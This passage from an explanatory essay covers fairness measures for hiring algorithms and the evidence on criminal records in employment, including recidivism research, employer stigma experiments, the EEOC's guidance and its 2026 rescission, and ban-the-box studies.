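The false positive rate is 100 / 500, or 20%, in group A and 60 / 700, or about 8.6%, in group B.

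In both groups, 80% of the applicants the system selects will do the job well, so the employer has no reason to trust one group's recruits less than the other's. Suitable applicants also have an 80% chance of being selected, whichever group they belong to. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get the job as one from group B.

Rejected applicants from group A have a different complaint. Of the 500 people rejected from their group, 100 (20%) were suitable, compared with 60 of the 700 rejected from group B (about 8.6%). These percentages match the false positive rates only because, in this example, the system wrongly selects as many people from each group as it wrongly rejects. The system selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.6.

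The firm could equalise the false positive rates by selecting 140 of the 700 unsuitable applicants in group B. But then only 240 of the 380 people it selected from group B (63%) would do the job well, compared with 80% in group A. Managers who noticed this might start to distrust recruits from group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores, without assuming any cut-off. Suppose a score is calibrated, which means that of the applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70% are suitable in each group. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate, p. If unsuitable applicants have an average score of x and suitable ones an average of y,

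(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the left-hand fraction is undefined.

An auditor can calculate all of these measures, but somebody else has to decide which matters most. The base rates may also be wrong. If group B's 30% comes from prejudiced managers' ratings, every figure based on it is wrong too.

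### Fairness rules that do harm

Firms and regulators might respond by choosing one measure and making every system satisfy it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that this can hurt the people it is meant to protect. They used data on 18,000 patients to decide whom to screen for diabetes, assuming that screening benefits anyone with a risk above 1.5%. They then tried three common rules.

The first approach was to ignore race and ethnicity. The model then estimated the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient of a certain weight and height at 1.15%, too low for screening, but the actual rate for such patients was close to 2%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they were likely to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have had one likely to do them more harm than good.

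The second rule required equal screening rates. A single threshold of 1.5% selected 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Screening 85% of each group meant raising the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lowering it to about 1% for white patients, so some patients in both groups got the wrong decision. The third rule required the system to miss the same share of people with diabetes in each group, which did similar harm.

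These results do not transfer directly to hiring. A low-risk patient is better off without an unnecessary test, but a low-scoring applicant usually still wants the job. Jobs are also scarce, so a lower cut-off for one group helps some of its members at the expense of other applicants.

Another example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues is closer to hiring. They simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides for people who might otherwise miss a court date and go to jail. Black residents lived further from the court on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible got 730 more people to court but gave only about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced that number to 710. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the most efficient option. The simulation showed that equal shares would mean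 20 fewer court appearances, but people still had to decide whether that was acceptable.

### Applicants whom the firm never tried

All these measures depend on knowing who would have done the job well. A firm knows this only for the people it hired, and how it chose them can distort the data in either direction.

Suppose a prejudiced manager hires men who interview fairly well but only women who interview brilliantly, and the firm keeps no record of interviews. The women he hires will tend to outperform men with the same written qualifications. A system trained on his hires' performance will therefore overrate other women who apply. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) calls this bias reversal and uses it to challenge the belief that a system trained on biased decisions must inherit the bias.

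The opposite can also happen. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those with below-average interviews. A system trained on their performance will underrate women. If the system instead predicts whom the manager would hire, it will copy his prejudice in both cases.

A firm can even profit from copying a manager's prejudice. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) models an unprejudiced firm that gets its data from a prejudiced manager. If he is only mildly prejudiced, the firm profits more by training its system on the performance of the people he hired, but beyond a certain level of prejudice, it profits more by copying his decisions.

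Researchers can sometimes use random assignment to estimate the missing outcomes. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City, where nobody knows how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, so the economists could estimate these outcomes by comparing judges. They found that two prediction models discriminated against Black defendants, even though the training data did not include race. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they removed the discrimination while making the predictions more accurate.

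### Interviewing people in order to learn

An employer can also collect the missing outcomes by interviewing some applicants unlike those it usually selects. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had interviewed about 5% of the applicants.

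The researchers built two systems with the same inputs and the same target, which was whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. They trained both on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then tested them on later applications. The conventional system chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploratory system added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + α × B

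B is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the data, and α sets how much weight B gets. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and a bonus of 4 points, while another has 17% and a bonus of 10. The conventional system ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploratory system ranks the second higher. As the company interviews more people like the second applicant, the bonus for such applicants shrinks.

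| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional system | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploratory system | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two systems are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the systems selected. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from those of similar applicants whom the company did interview. This works only if recruiters had no important information missing from the data, which is plausible because they chose whom to interview without meeting the applicants.

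Two other comparisons support the estimates. Among the people it interviewed, the company hired about 17% of those ranked in the top half only by the exploratory system, compared with 6% of those ranked there only by the recruiters' estimated preferences. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the stricter recruiters did not choose better people. This suggests that recruiters were not spotting talent that the data missed.

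These results show a weakness in the method of dividing up a gap. An auditor of the conventional system could have retrained it on the same data, found no better prediction, and concluded that Black and Hispanic applicants were less qualified. In the formula, errors caused by too little data belong to the training term, but the auditor could not have measured them without outcomes for people the company had never interviewed.

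The study also bears on whether a system should be given an applicant's race. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploratory system, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. Both were still higher than the recruiters achieved. The version without this information would also be easier to defend in court.

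Compared with the recruiters, the exploratory system shows no conflict between the company's interest and wider access to interviews. The choice between the exploratory and conventional systems is less clear. The conventional system had a somewhat higher hiring rate overall, although the difference had disappeared by the end of the test. A company that cares only about filling this year's vacancies might still choose the conventional system.

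The weakest part of the study is its target, managers' hiring decisions, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have been biased. The researchers had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people in the training data, and managers may have been biased in those ratings too. The true benefits of exploration could be larger than the study suggests if managers were prejudiced against Black and Hispanic applicants, or smaller if they favoured these applicants to make the company more diverse.

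Exploration also requires an employer willing to take chances. The estimates relied on recruiters having interviewed at least some people similar to those the systems chose. A warehouse that has always rejected applicants with convictions would have to hire some of them, or get the evidence from employers that already have.

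## What old criminal records predict, and what employers and society want

A warehouse that has never hired anyone with a conviction can use evidence from criminologists, who have measured how the risk of a new offence changes over time. Most of the reoffending that police detect happens within three years of an arrest, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. Researchers agree on this general pattern but disagree about when an old record stops predicting new offences, and the answer depends on whom they compare the former offender with.

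### How the risk falls with time

Part of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people receive a first conviction in the same year, and 500 of them eventually offend again: 400 within five years, 80 in the next five and 20 after that.

| Years without a new offence | People still in the group | Of these, number who will offend later | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 600 | 100 | 17% |
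| 10 | 520 | 20 | 4% |

In this invented example, the risk falls because the people most likely to reoffend have done so and left the group, not because anyone has reformed. In reality, the risk also falls because people commit fewer crimes as they get older.

An employer who reads that half of convicted people reoffend and applies that figure to a man convicted ten years ago would overestimate his risk more than tenfold. Shawn Bushway and colleagues at the research institute RAND made this point in *Providing Another Chance* (2022). Their reset principle is that an employer should estimate the risk as of the day of the background check, not the day of the conviction.

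Criminologists usually calculate the risk of arrest over short periods. The hazard rate is the probability that someone who has stayed out of trouble until now will be arrested in, say, the next year. In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Bushway used data on men born in 1958 who grew up in Philadelphia to ask whether the rate for people with a record ever falls to that of people without one. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Megan Kurlychek*, the two groups' risks were similar but not equal after six to seven years.

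The same three researchers then used police contact records to study people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin. In *Enduring Risk* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2007), they reported little or no distinguishable difference after about seven years. The study followed only hundreds of men from one city, and a study of that size can easily miss a small difference, so the result may not be stronger than the one from Philadelphia, even though it sounds stronger.

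Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) did a much larger study in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*. They used the records of 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to follow them for 25 years, and calculated when each group's hazard rate fell to the arrest rate of the general population of the same age. For people first arrested at 18, this took 7.7 years for robbery, 4.3 for aggravated assault and 3.8 for burglary. People who were older at their first arrest generally reached this point sooner.

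These studies mostly concern young people with one arrest or conviction. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) used Dutch data to examine people with longer records. Young people with a single conviction came to resemble people without convictions after about ten years, and older first offenders did so sooner. People with many convictions took more than 20 years to do so or never did.

The warehouse applicant is 35 and has one conviction, from when he was 20. He is past the point of convergence in all of these studies. But they all rely on official records, so a man who offended without getting caught, or who was arrested after moving to another state, may look as if he had stayed out of trouble.

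### Similar to whom?

Blumstein and Nakamura compared former offenders with everybody of the same age and with people of the same age who had never been arrested. The first standard is easier to meet, because the general population includes people with records, who raise its average. The second is so strict that a former offender may come very close to it without ever meeting it.

Sedgwick's *Overview of Selected Current Research on the Usefulness of Criminal Background Check* (2010) criticised the 2006 paper by Kurlychek and colleagues and the one by Blumstein and Nakamura, arguing that there is no universal threshold for treating two applicants as similar. Sedgwick wrote for the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group for companies that sell information about people, which had an obvious interest in background checks being considered useful. He still has a point, because a risk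 small enough for a warehouse may be too large for a nursery. But this is a reason for employers to set different thresholds for different jobs, and it doesn't justify having no threshold at all.

The warehouse needs to compare this man with the next candidate, who may not be typical of the general population or of people with clean records. Another paper by Bushway and colleagues, *Barred from Employment* (2022), found that more than half of unemployed American men in their thirties had been arrested at least once. If the warehouse turns away everyone with any kind of record, it may be left with few applicants, and the best of them may be much worse at the job.

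The size of the difference in risk also matters more than whether it has disappeared. If one man has a 1% chance of arrest in the next year and another has a 0.5% chance, a large enough study will show that the first is twice as risky, but an employer who hires him instead of the second takes on only an extra half a percentage point of risk.

### Reoffending and job performance

Even that half-point is a risk of arrest, and most arrests have nothing to do with an employer. A man who gets into a fight outside a bar may be a reliable forklift driver, and an employee can be late, rude or careless without breaking any law. Researchers have to follow people with records at work to learn how they do there, and few have managed it.

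*Criminal Background and Job Performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) found that sales and customer-service employees with criminal records were no more likely than others to lose their jobs involuntarily and much less likely to quit. Firms dismissed them for misconduct slightly more often, but the difference appeared only in sales jobs. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (Lundquist, Pager and Strader, 2018) found that US military recruits with felony-level records left early at about the same rate as other recruits and were promoted faster and to higher ranks.

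These findings suggest that employers may be wrong about what a record predicts. They also show how much a screening system's scores can depend on what it is built to predict. A system built to predict length of stay might give people with records a higher score, while one built to predict dismissal for misconduct might give them a lower one.

However, the people in both studies had already passed a selection process. The military admits recruits with serious records only after reviewing each one closely, and an ordinary firm that hires someone despite a conviction has probably seen something it likes. These employees may therefore be better than the average applicant with a record. The results show that employers can find good workers among people with records, but not what would happen if a firm stopped looking at records altogether.

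### What the employer fears and what society wants

Employers have three main reasons to be cautious about hiring people with criminal records. The first is direct loss, such as theft or damage. The second is a negligent hiring lawsuit, in which someone harmed by an employee claims that the employer should have foreseen the danger and hired someone else. Sugie, Zatz and Augustine (2020) point out in *Employer aversion to criminal records* that customers can sue on these grounds but co-workers generally cannot, because workers' compensation laws stop employees from suing their employers for negligence. The third is that customers or staff may not want to deal with someone who has a record, whatever the real risk.

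Society also has an interest in this decision. Many people believe that punishment should end when the sentence does. If every employer turns the warehouse applicant away, he is still being punished at 35 for a theft he committed at 20, although no judge ordered that. This view does not depend on the results of the studies of reoffending.

Work may also prevent crime. The sociologist Christopher Uggen (2000) analysed an experiment that offered basic jobs to a randomly chosen group of people with criminal histories. The offer made people aged 27 or over less likely to offend, but made little difference to younger people. If this result holds more widely, an employer that hires a former offender reduces the risk of crime for everyone else but receives nothing in return.

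Finally, a record reflects what the police did as well as what the person did. Sugie and colleagues cite estimates that 13% of American men and 33% of African American men have a felony conviction. Illegal drug use is common in all social groups, but police are more likely to arrest people from minorities in poor areas. As a result, the warehouse may find a record for only one of two people who behaved the same way.

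### An invented case

Whether these interests conflict depends on the numbers. Suppose an applicant with a conviction would be worth $500 more to a firm than the next candidate, but would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a $150,000 loss. The expected cost of that added risk is 0.005 × $150,000 = $750, so the firm is $250 better off if it refuses him.

Society would gain $2,000 if the firm hired him, perhaps because he would be less likely to commit crimes or need public support. This figure has to allow for the next candidate, who would lose the job, and for any harm to other people that the firm would not have to pay for. After subtracting the firm's $250 loss, the hire is worth $1,750 overall. A payment of $250 to the firm would resolve the conflict.

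Several years later, the added risk has fallen to 0.1 points, with an expected cost of $150. The firm would now gain $350 from hiring him. If it still refuses, it is making a mistake or acting on stigma.

| Added risk | Expected cost to the firm | Firm's gain from hiring | Gain including society's $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | $3,000 | −$2,500 | −$500 |
| 0.5 points | $750 | −$250 | $1,750 |
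| 0.1 points | $150 | $350 | $2,350 |

The top row shows a case where refusal is right for everybody, such as very soon after a serious offence. With these figures, the firm should hire him once the added risk is below about 0.33 percentage points ($500 / $150,000), while society would want him hired once it is below about 1.67 points ($2,500 / $150,000). The firm and society therefore disagree only while the risk is between these two thresholds. As a record ages, the added risk falls into that range and eventually below it.

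A manager who rejects the man never has to say which row he thinks applies. The designers of a screening system may not say either, but an auditor can measure how many points the system deducts for a conviction and whether the deduction shrinks as the conviction ages. If the system deducts as much after fifteen years as after one, the employer will struggle to defend the deduction as a calculation of risk.

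The weakness of the calculation is the 0.5. Studies of reoffending measure arrests, and studies of employees measure dismissals and promotions, but neither measures a rare $150,000 loss. A firm with 20 employees will probably never collect enough data to estimate the figure itself. An honest employer may therefore be guessing, and can pick a guess that supports what he already wanted to do.

### The same conduct with and without a record

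If employers care only about risk, it should not matter how they find out what an applicant did. Sugie and colleagues built an experiment on this idea. In spring 2017 they recruited 2,841 people who made hiring decisions for US firms and showed each of them one fictitious applicant for entry-level work. The file contained a job application, a background check and a Facebook page. There were four versions:

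1. The Facebook page had a neutral post, and the background check was clear.
2. In the Facebook post, the applicant wrote that he hadn't touched cocaine for two years. The background check was still clear.
3. The file had the same post, plus an arrest for possessing cocaine that did not lead to a conviction.
4. The file had the same post, plus an arrest and a felony conviction for possessing cocaine.

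Education and work history were the same in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to call the applicant back or interview him. They also rated how well descriptions such as "hard worker" and "late or absent often" fitted him, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single score.

| Applicant | Likelihood of a callback or interview | Expected conduct at work |
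|---|---|---|
| No sign of drug use | 3.69 | 4.74 |
| Facebook post only | 3.37 | 4.52 |
| Post and arrest | 3.26 | 4.44 |
| Post and conviction | 3.19 | 4.36 |

The drug use alone lowered the chance of a callback by 0.32 points, and the conviction lowered it by another 0.18. The official record accounted for somewhat over a third of the total penalty, and for about two fifths of the penalty on expected conduct at work.

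Participants expected the convicted applicant to be more likely to use drugs or alcohol at work than the one with only the Facebook post, perhaps because they thought that police catch only the heavier users. But when Sugie and colleagues adjusted for this expectation, the convicted applicant still scored lower on general conduct. Participants also expected him to be late more often and to use more inappropriate language, neither of which they expected of the man who had only admitted to the same addiction. Sugie and colleagues interpret this as stigma, meaning that the label itself makes people think worse of someone, whatever he did to get it.

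Fear of lawsuits doesn't fit the results well either. If liability were the reason, the conviction should have mattered most for jobs dealing with customers, who can sue. But it mattered similarly for office jobs, where the people at risk are mainly co-workers. For manual labour, participants treated the man with the conviction much like the man with only the Facebook post. Company rules also don't fully explain the results. About a quarter of participants said their firm automatically disqualified people with convictions, and 12% said the law prevented them from hiring the applicant. When the researchers left out that 12%, the difference in expected conduct remained. Most of the differences in callback likelihood were similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

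The effects are modest. The conviction lowered the likelihood of a callback by only a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the post alone, and this result was weaker among participants who passed an attention check. The participants were also answering a survey and had no job to fill. They showed no racial bias, although experiments with real employers have repeatedly found it, so they may have been careful about how they answered, or may not have noticed the skin colour of the cartoon figure on the Facebook page.

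The design is also a problem because the convicted applicant had both the post and the record, which gave participants two pieces of evidence against him instead of one. Sugie and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the record made no difference for manual jobs. Their answer is fair but incomplete, since employers may worry less about past drug use when filling those jobs.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether participants were right. A manager who expects people with convictions to be late more often is applying a stereotype, but he would still make money from it if it were true. Calling the reaction stigma explains where the belief comes from, but we can only learn whether the belief costs the firm money by comparing it with how people with records perform. The few studies of employees suggest that much of it is wrong.

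The finding about manual work is mildly encouraging for the warehouse applicant. The firm may object more to the theft itself than to the label, in which case fifteen honest years ought to count in his favour. But Sugie and colleagues studied drug possession, and they expect employers to be more averse to applicants with records of theft or violence.

The same experiment would be easy to run on a language model that screens résumés. A tester could submit thousands of applications in two versions, both admitting the same past conduct but only one including the official record of conviction, and learn whether the model reacts to the conduct or to the conviction itself.

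### The dispute over "rational discrimination"

Zatz, a law professor and one of the researchers behind the experiment, places it in a long-running argument about discrimination law. Critics from law and economics argue that competition drives out employers who discriminate only out of dislike, so the discrimination that survives must be a rational way of controlling costs. They conclude that banning it is inefficient and unfair to employers. They also think banning the use of criminal records will backfire, because employers will look for substitutes and may turn away Black men in general.

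Zatz answers that employers are not behaving like rational risk managers. If their caution is partly stigma, then even someone who wants the law to stop only irrational discrimination has a reason to regulate it. The experiment partly supports this answer, but most of the penalty came from the conduct, so a critic could accept the result and still say that employers are mainly managing risk.

His other answer, which does not depend on the experiment, is that discrimination law has never excused employers merely because discrimination is profitable, whether they rely on accurate statistics or give in to their customers. Sugie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to criminal records, arguing that an employer who rejects former offenders to please customers is passing on the customers' stigma. Employers might use race as a substitute for records, but Zatz argues that letting them exclude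 people with records is the wrong way to fight racial exclusion.

The comparison with race and sex has limits. Most people with a conviction did something to get it, whereas nobody chooses their race, and many voters would think it reasonable for an employer to ask about a conviction. The comparison is more persuasive for old convictions than for recent ones, because after fifteen years a record is little help in judging how someone behaves now. Unequal policing also strengthens the comparison, because it means a record partly reflects where someone lived.

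### Should the employer or the public pay?

Even if everyone agreed that hiring the man in the invented case would cost the firm $250 and bring society $2,000, someone would still have to pay the $250. The critics say that if the public wants former offenders to have jobs, it should pay, through subsidies or by preparing people better for work. Zatz notes that opponents of disability law made the same argument about the cost of adapting workplaces, which Congress nevertheless placed on employers.

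If the firm obeys the law, the total gain is $1,750 whoever pays. The choice between a legal duty and a payment affects who bears the cost and how people behave. A legal duty would cost the most for firms that receive many applications from people with records, often those offering low-paid work. It would also give a manager an incentive to reject the man and cite something else, such as a poor "fit". A payment removes that incentive. Automated screening weakens this objection to a legal duty, since a counterfactual query can show whether the conviction was the real reason for the rejection.

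A different drawback of payments is that some of the money goes to firms that would have hired the person anyway. Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2023) provide the best evidence on this in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*. They worked with a national platform that businesses use to find temporary workers, and asked hiring managers at nearly 1,000 businesses whether they would accept workers with records. The answers could affect whom the platform sent them, so the managers had a reason to be truthful.

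Without any inducement, 39% of the businesses were willing to take workers with criminal records. The share rose above 50% when the researchers offered insurance against crime and safety problems, a performance review from one earlier job, or a background check covering only the past year. Wage subsidies could achieve a similar increase, but at a much higher cost. The platform later relaxed its own rules on records and offered the insurance to businesses that wanted it.

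At these percentages, a subsidy can quickly become expensive. Suppose 100 firms each have one job to fill, 39 would hire someone with a record anyway, and a $250 payment persuades another 11. If all 50 can claim the money, the public spends $12,500 to get 11 extra hires, or about $1,136 each. That is less than the $2,000 gain from each hire in the invented case, but more than four times the $250 each reluctant firm needed.

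Insurance instead covers the rare, large loss that the firm fears. A small business may refuse even a tiny risk of losing $150,000, because one such loss could close it. An insurer can spread that risk over thousands of firms. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium equals the expected loss, which is $150 if the added risk is 0.1 percentage points and $750 if it is 0.5.

Insurance gives a way to tell a mistake about risk from a real conflict. If a firm believes the risk is 0.5 points but the insurer knows it is 0.1, the firm can buy cover for $150, hire the man and gain $350 without a subsidy. If the risk really is 0.5 points, the $750 premium is more than the $500 he is worth to the firm, so the firm will refuse unless somebody else pays at least $250 of it. If the firm refuses even when full insurance is free, its reason must be something insurance doesn't cover, such as customers'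 reactions, the trouble of handling an incident, or stigma.

In the experiment, nearly half of the businesses still refused after being offered insurance. Some may have had good reasons, because the insurance had limits and could not restore a damaged reputation. The success of the performance review and the one-year background check suggests that many others lacked information about the particular worker. Better information can reduce this kind of statistical discrimination, and those businesses may never have been in much conflict with society. But the results concern temporary workers, whom a business can easily send back, and firms may be more careful when filling permanent jobs.

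### From the railroad clerk to the EEOC's guidance

US law reached a similar compromise between risk and time long before these studies. In 1970 Buck Green, a Black man who had recently left prison after serving a sentence for refusing military service, applied to be a clerk at the Missouri Pacific Railroad. The railroad rejected him under a 1948 rule that excluded anyone convicted of anything more serious than a minor traffic offence.

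Green sued under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a federal appeals court decided *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* in 1975. The rule excluded 53 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white applicants. The court found a disparate impact and rejected the railroad's justifications, which included fear of theft and of liability for employees' actions. It could think of no business need that would justify putting every person with a conviction permanently out of work.

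An audit that reported only the impact ratio would have missed the racial disparity in the railroad's rule. The rule let through 947 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 978 of every 1,000 white applicants, a ratio of about 0.97, far above the warning sign of 0.8. The disparity is obvious only in the rejections, where the Black rate was more than twice the white rate.

After a second appeal in 1977, the railroad could still take convictions into account, but it had to consider how serious the offence was, how much time had passed since the conviction or the end of the sentence, and what the job involved. Lawyers call these the Green factors.

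The EEOC made these three factors the core of its 2012 guidance. It told employers that automatically excluding everyone with a record could violate Title VII through disparate impact. It advised them to design a screen around the three factors and, in most cases, to give anyone it excluded a chance to explain. According to Sugie and colleagues, the EEOC distinguished arrests from convictions because only a conviction establishes that the person did what was charged. They also report that it considered a theft conviction more relevant for a truck driver alone with valuable cargo than for someone selling by telephone.

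The warehouse applicant's theft is relevant to the job because he would be working around goods he could steal. But he committed it fifteen years ago, and the studies of reoffending suggest that the fifteen years since then should count heavily in his favour. The EEOC did not set a number of years after which an employer must ignore a conviction, so two careful employers could follow its guidance and reach opposite decisions.

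Texas challenged the guidance because its agencies refused to hire people with felony convictions for some jobs. It claimed that the EEOC had in effect made a binding rule without the power to do so. In 2019 a federal appeals court agreed, in an opinion by Judge Jerry Smith, and barred the EEOC from treating the guidance as binding. Employers could still use the guidance as advice about how the agency understood the law. SHRM's *Texas Wins Challenge to EEOC Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* reported the outcome to human-resources managers, many of whom had been relying on the guidance.

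### The rescission of October 2026

The White House budget office indicated on 6 October 2026 that it had received a draft rule to rescind the guidance, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records* (2026). The commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind it on 28 October, and the EEOC announced the next day that the rescission had taken effect immediately. Colvin names Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal as the lone dissenter.

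Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, said the decision reaffirmed the commitment to enforce Title VII consistently with the Constitution and with the limits Congress had placed on the EEOC's authority. This reason resembles Texas's argument and fits the wider federal retreat from disparate impact. It concerns the agency's powers, not whether people with old convictions are dangerous, and the research on reoffending had not changed.

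The EEOC also stated that the vote did not revive the earlier policy statements that the 2012 guidance had replaced, so employers cannot rely on them. Employers can keep any lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance, such as considering the age of a conviction.

JustLeadershipUSA (2026), an organisation founded and led by people who have been in prison, opposed the vote. Its vice president, Troy Glover, said that the guidance had set out simple questions for employers about the offence, how long ago it happened and whether it mattered for the job. The organisation expects Black and Hispanic applicants to suffer most. It also argues that hiring people with records would benefit the economy by more than $70 billion a year.

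Its statement also stresses that Title VII and the court decisions interpreting it still apply after the vote, so a rejected applicant can still sue for disparate treatment or disparate impact. In Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance*, published before the vote, attorneys who advise employers warned that dropping the guidance would not remove the legal risks of asking about criminal histories. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) also reminded employers that federal, state and local hiring laws still matter.

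One of the remaining federal laws is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers background reports that employers buy from outside companies. The employer must get the applicant's permission before ordering a report. If it intends to reject him because of what the report contains, it must first give him a copy. This exposes the decision slightly, because the applicant learns that the record played a part and can correct mistakes in it. The employer does not have this duty if he disclosed the conviction himself on the application form.

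Many states and cities go further and require employers to judge each applicant's history individually. New York City has had a Fair Chance Act since 2015. Littler's *New York City Commission on Human Rights Adopts Final Rules Implementing Amendments* (2026) reports that the city adopted new rules under the act on 7 October, one day after the notice from the White House budget office. An employer with warehouses in several states may therefore have to consider the age of a conviction in one state but not another.

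The ban on disparate treatment did not depend on the 2012 guidance, so the warehouse still cannot forgive a theft conviction in a white applicant and hold the same conviction against a Black one. But it could reject both men for a theft from fifteen years ago. Unless a state or local law applied, they would have to bring their own lawsuit and show that the policy had a disparate impact.

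## Hiding the record or letting the system weigh it

Now that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance, states and cities are largely responsible for protecting people with old convictions. They can hide a conviction from employers, or let employers see it and regulate how much it counts. Most lawmakers have preferred to hide it, but employers who can't see records may use race to guess who has one.

### How the law hides a record

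Fair-chance laws often delay when employers can ask about criminal records. Campaigners call them "ban the box" laws, after the box on application forms that people with convictions have to tick. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some such law, though only 15 states covered private employers. New Jersey lets employers ask after the first interview, while New York City makes them wait until they have made a conditional offer. Supporters hope that a manager who has met an applicant will find it harder to reject him.

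Other laws limit how far back a background check may go. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars companies that sell background reports from including charges more than seven years old that didn't lead to a conviction, if the job pays less than $75,000 a year. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions. Maryland applies a seven-year limit to convictions too, but only for jobs paying less than $20,000. The federal limit does not cover employers who search court records themselves.

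States can also seal or expunge the record itself. Grawert and Stroud explain in *New York's Clean Slate Act* (2025) that expungement in effect erases a record, while sealing restricts who can see it. New York chose sealing, so police and some employers can still see sealed records. People traditionally had to petition a court to clear a record, but newer "clean slate" laws clear eligible records automatically. According to Accurate's *Clean Slate Laws* (2026), Connecticut's law erases most misdemeanor convictions after seven years and some felonies after ten, although the state has been slow to carry it out. Illinois's law took effect in June 2026, but automatic sealing will not begin until 2029.

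### What employers did when the box disappeared

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested what happens when employers can no longer ask about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place banned the question in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction.

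Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not affect their forms. Agan and Starr used these employers to account for other changes during the year. They calculated how much the racial gap in callbacks grew at employers that had to remove the question, then subtracted the change at employers that had never asked it.

Slides on the experiment published by the Minneapolis Fed (2018) give these callback rates:

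| Applicants | Before, with a conviction | Before, without one | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

Before the laws, a conviction mattered a great deal and race only slightly, with white applicants receiving 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, the gap grew to 43%. White men with convictions gained the most, while Black men without convictions could no longer show that their records were clean.

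A rough calculation shows what employers may have been assuming. If they treated each Black applicant as an average of someone with a conviction and someone without, a rate of 10.3% implies that they thought 57% had one:

(13.4 − 10.3) / (13.4 − 8.0) = 0.57

The real figure for African American men is about 33%. White applicants did slightly better after the laws than white men with clean records had before, as if employers assumed that none of them had a conviction. Agan and Starr also concluded that employers exaggerated the racial difference in conviction rates.

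On these figures, Black applicants as a group would gain from the laws only if more than 57% of them had convictions. If a third have convictions, the group's average callback rate falls from 11.6% to 10.3%. Employers also lose, because they pass over good workers due to a false belief.

Employers did not seem to use every available clue that an applicant might have been in prison. In an earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr report that they also varied whether applicants had a one-year employment gap and whether they had an equivalency certificate instead of a high school diploma. Neither significantly affected callbacks.

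### Whether fewer Black men found work

An applicant who misses out on a callback may still find work elsewhere, so Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, looked at employment. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times between 2004 and 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have been in prison recently.

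After a place adopted a law, young Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 5.1%. The fall for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, but the evidence was weaker. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have jobs, which suggests that employers were avoiding people they thought had recently left prison rather than Black workers in general. The effect was also smaller where Black people made up more of the population and when unemployment was low, conditions in which employers have fewer other applicants and find it harder to reject a whole group.

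Later research casts doubt on these results. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, showed no significant effect. Doleac and Hansen had warned that the larger survey changed its employment questions in 2008, making comparisons across that year unreliable.

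Kaestner and Wang extended the data to 2019. They found a similar fall in young Black men's employment up to 2014, then a rise of about two points between 2014 and 2019. Over the whole period, they found no statistically significant effect. The early fall came largely from laws that covered only state government jobs, and was implausibly large for laws that affected so few employers. Laws covering private employers were rare until 2014, so Doleac and Hansen's data provide little evidence about the kind of law that Agan and Starr tested.

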